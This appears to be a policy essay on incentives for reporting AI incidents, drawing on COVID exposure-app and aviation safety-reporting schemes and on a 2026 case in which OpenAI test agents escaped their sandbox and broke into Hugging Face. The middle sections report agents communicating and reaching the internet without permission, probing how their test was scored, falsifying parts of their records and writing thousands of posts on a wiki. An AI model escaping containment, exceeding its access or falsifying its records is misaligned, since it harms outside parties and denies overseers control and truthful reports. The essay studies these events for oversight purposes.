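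Elsewhere, the main obstacle was often getting a code. Many health authorities had contact tracers read codes over the phone, and the tracers could not keep up. American states then began to text the codes automatically. In Washington State, the number of people who used a code rose from 1.8 to 9.6 per cent of confirmed cases. These figures are not comparable with Singapore's, because they include infected people who never had the app. If a third of infected people had it, 9.6 per cent of cases would be about 29 per cent of infected users. The 9.6 and 29 per cent figures are upper bounds, since some people installed the system only after the text arrived.

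Germany let users consent when they took the test, so its app could send warnings as soon as it received a positive result. In Britain, some people used the NHS app to get their results but chose not to warn anyone. Masel and colleagues do not know whether these users distrusted the promise of anonymity, wanted to spare their friends from quarantine, or said no because they were under stress.

The increase in Washington suggests that an easier procedure can raise reporting a lot without changing attitudes. An AI developer could likewise agree in advance which alerts trigger a report, instead of meeting about each one while its reputation is at stake. The comparison is weaker for motives, because a company's report may be evidence of negligence, while an infected person had usually done nothing wrong.

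Health authorities insisted on codes to prevent false alarms, for instance on the day of an election. A channel for public reports about AI faces a similar problem, since rivals or pranksters could flood it with false reports. But the California office can check a report before acting on it, so it doesn't need to make reports hard to file.

### Confidentiality and immunity in aviation

Aviation has dealt for decades with the fear of being punished for reporting mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks earlier, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the next year. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish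 pilots, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a form. NASA's analysts read it, call the person if they need more information, and return the part of the form with the person's name on it. They then remove identifying details from the report and add it to a public database. NASA also sends warnings to the FAA and airports, and publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons, so people who report can see that someone used their information.

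The FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no recorded violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation, and the immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

NASA has received about two million reports, but that total does not show which feature persuaded people to file them. Some people file mainly to protect their licences. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also cannot show how often a mistake happens.

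A 2001 Danish law made incident reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential and protected most people who filed promptly from punishment. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase that large is unlikely to reflect worse flying. But the law also let courts fine people who failed to report, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the threat of fines and how much from the protection.

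AI laws only partly protect companies that report incidents. California's emergency office, which receives reports under SB 53, does not enforce the law, but it can pass reports to other state agencies, and a company gets no immunity for filing one. Singapore broke its promise to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, which suggests that any future guarantee about incident reports would have to override every other agency's power to obtain them.

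Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an incident could identify the company even without its name. Confidentiality may work better for individual engineers, who are numerous and often the first to notice problems.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

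In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion itself.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
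| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but does not grasp the wider problem |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report and OpenAI adds details |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

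OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and that some early signs should have led to a faster response. A 15-day deadline counted from late May would have expired about a month before the intrusion. But no legal deadline would have started in late May, because nobody had been harmed yet.

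The first public account was also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype never meant for release. Other AI executives demanded a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report but at first gave no date, and Hugging Face published its own report while OpenAI was still investigating (Fortune, 2026).

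California's law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because nobody died or was injured and the law excludes some behaviour during safety tests. The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies to a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception, and this test was designed to measure hacking. Investigators later found that some agents had falsified parts of their records, so a lawyer could argue that the law did apply, but would also have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

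The EU's code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the intrusion qualified, OpenAI had until 25 July to tell the AI Office. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported it, since these reports are confidential.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received more than a thousand complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack.

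OpenAI first described the models as fixated on obtaining the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A developer who protected only the answers would leave that motive in place.

The investigators were less independent than those in an official accident inquiry would be. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the investigation. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so it left OpenAI to examine why nobody acted on the signs in May.

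METR's researchers also acknowledge in a footnote that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in". They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not need to make that compromise. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

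### Disclosures after the intrusion

In early September outside researchers revealed another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the posts. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about them for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a research finding about misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such findings.

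The Next Web considers this partly right. The EU's code sets deadlines for reporting breaches and serious harm, but AI agents filling an abandoned website fit neither category well. Aviation reporting schemes are designed to collect this sort of near-miss because it can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This internal process addresses the point where information stalled in May. However, OpenAI still decides what to publish, and both the July and early September disclosures came only after revelations by outsiders.

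### California's lawsuit and the incentive to report

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (summarised in California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and published detailed reports.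 Its spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A simple model shows why the suit could affect reporting either way. Suppose a company loses *D* if it discloses an incident and *C* if it conceals one that later comes out, and the chance of that happening is *p*. A company that cared only about these losses would disclose if

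*D* < *p* × *C*

If disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million and one in five concealed incidents comes out, the loss from being caught must exceed $50 million for disclosure to cost less on average than concealment. Confidentiality and limited immunity reduce the cost of disclosure. Whistleblower protection and independent checks of company logs make concealed incidents more likely to come out, and penalties for concealment increase the loss from being caught.

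California's suit may raise both *D* and *C*. It challenges the difference between 80 and 27, which makes partial disclosure riskier and should encourage companies to publish more. But the suit also cites the incidents themselves as evidence of recklessness, and the figure of 80 came from OpenAI. Another company might respond by keeping fewer records or defining incidents more narrowly.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants the court to order changes and make the defendants give up profits, which is probably a greater threat to them. The suit is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on reporting.

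### Public demands and the proposed Manchester Compact

Protecting companies that report could be unpopular. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 89 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to disclose their safety tests. After the intrusion, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Iowa and Alabama attorneys general are elected Republicans and California's is a Democrat, so politicians in both parties apparently expect voters to approve of a tough response. This is only indirect evidence of public opinion, but a survey could ask people to choose between a scheme that names and fines every company and one that waives some fines but uncovers more incidents.

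The aviation rules suggest a compromise. A government could keep near-misses confidential and publish only the lessons, but disclose and investigate incidents that harm outsiders. Under such rules, OpenAI could have reported the warning signs in May with some protection, but it would have had none for the intrusion. The government could also penalize a company more for concealing an event than for reporting it honestly. The difficult cases would be near-misses so serious that the public could reasonably want to know which company was responsible.

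On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, an international agreement to be reached during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. Under two of them, developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. The other two concern human control and beneficial use.

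Informing the public would go beyond what European and American laws require, but the proposal does not yet define an incident, set a deadline or specify who would receive reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The government also plans to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours. The developer of an AI that carried out such an attack would have no duty to report it under the bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so a British duty on developers may have to wait for the G20.
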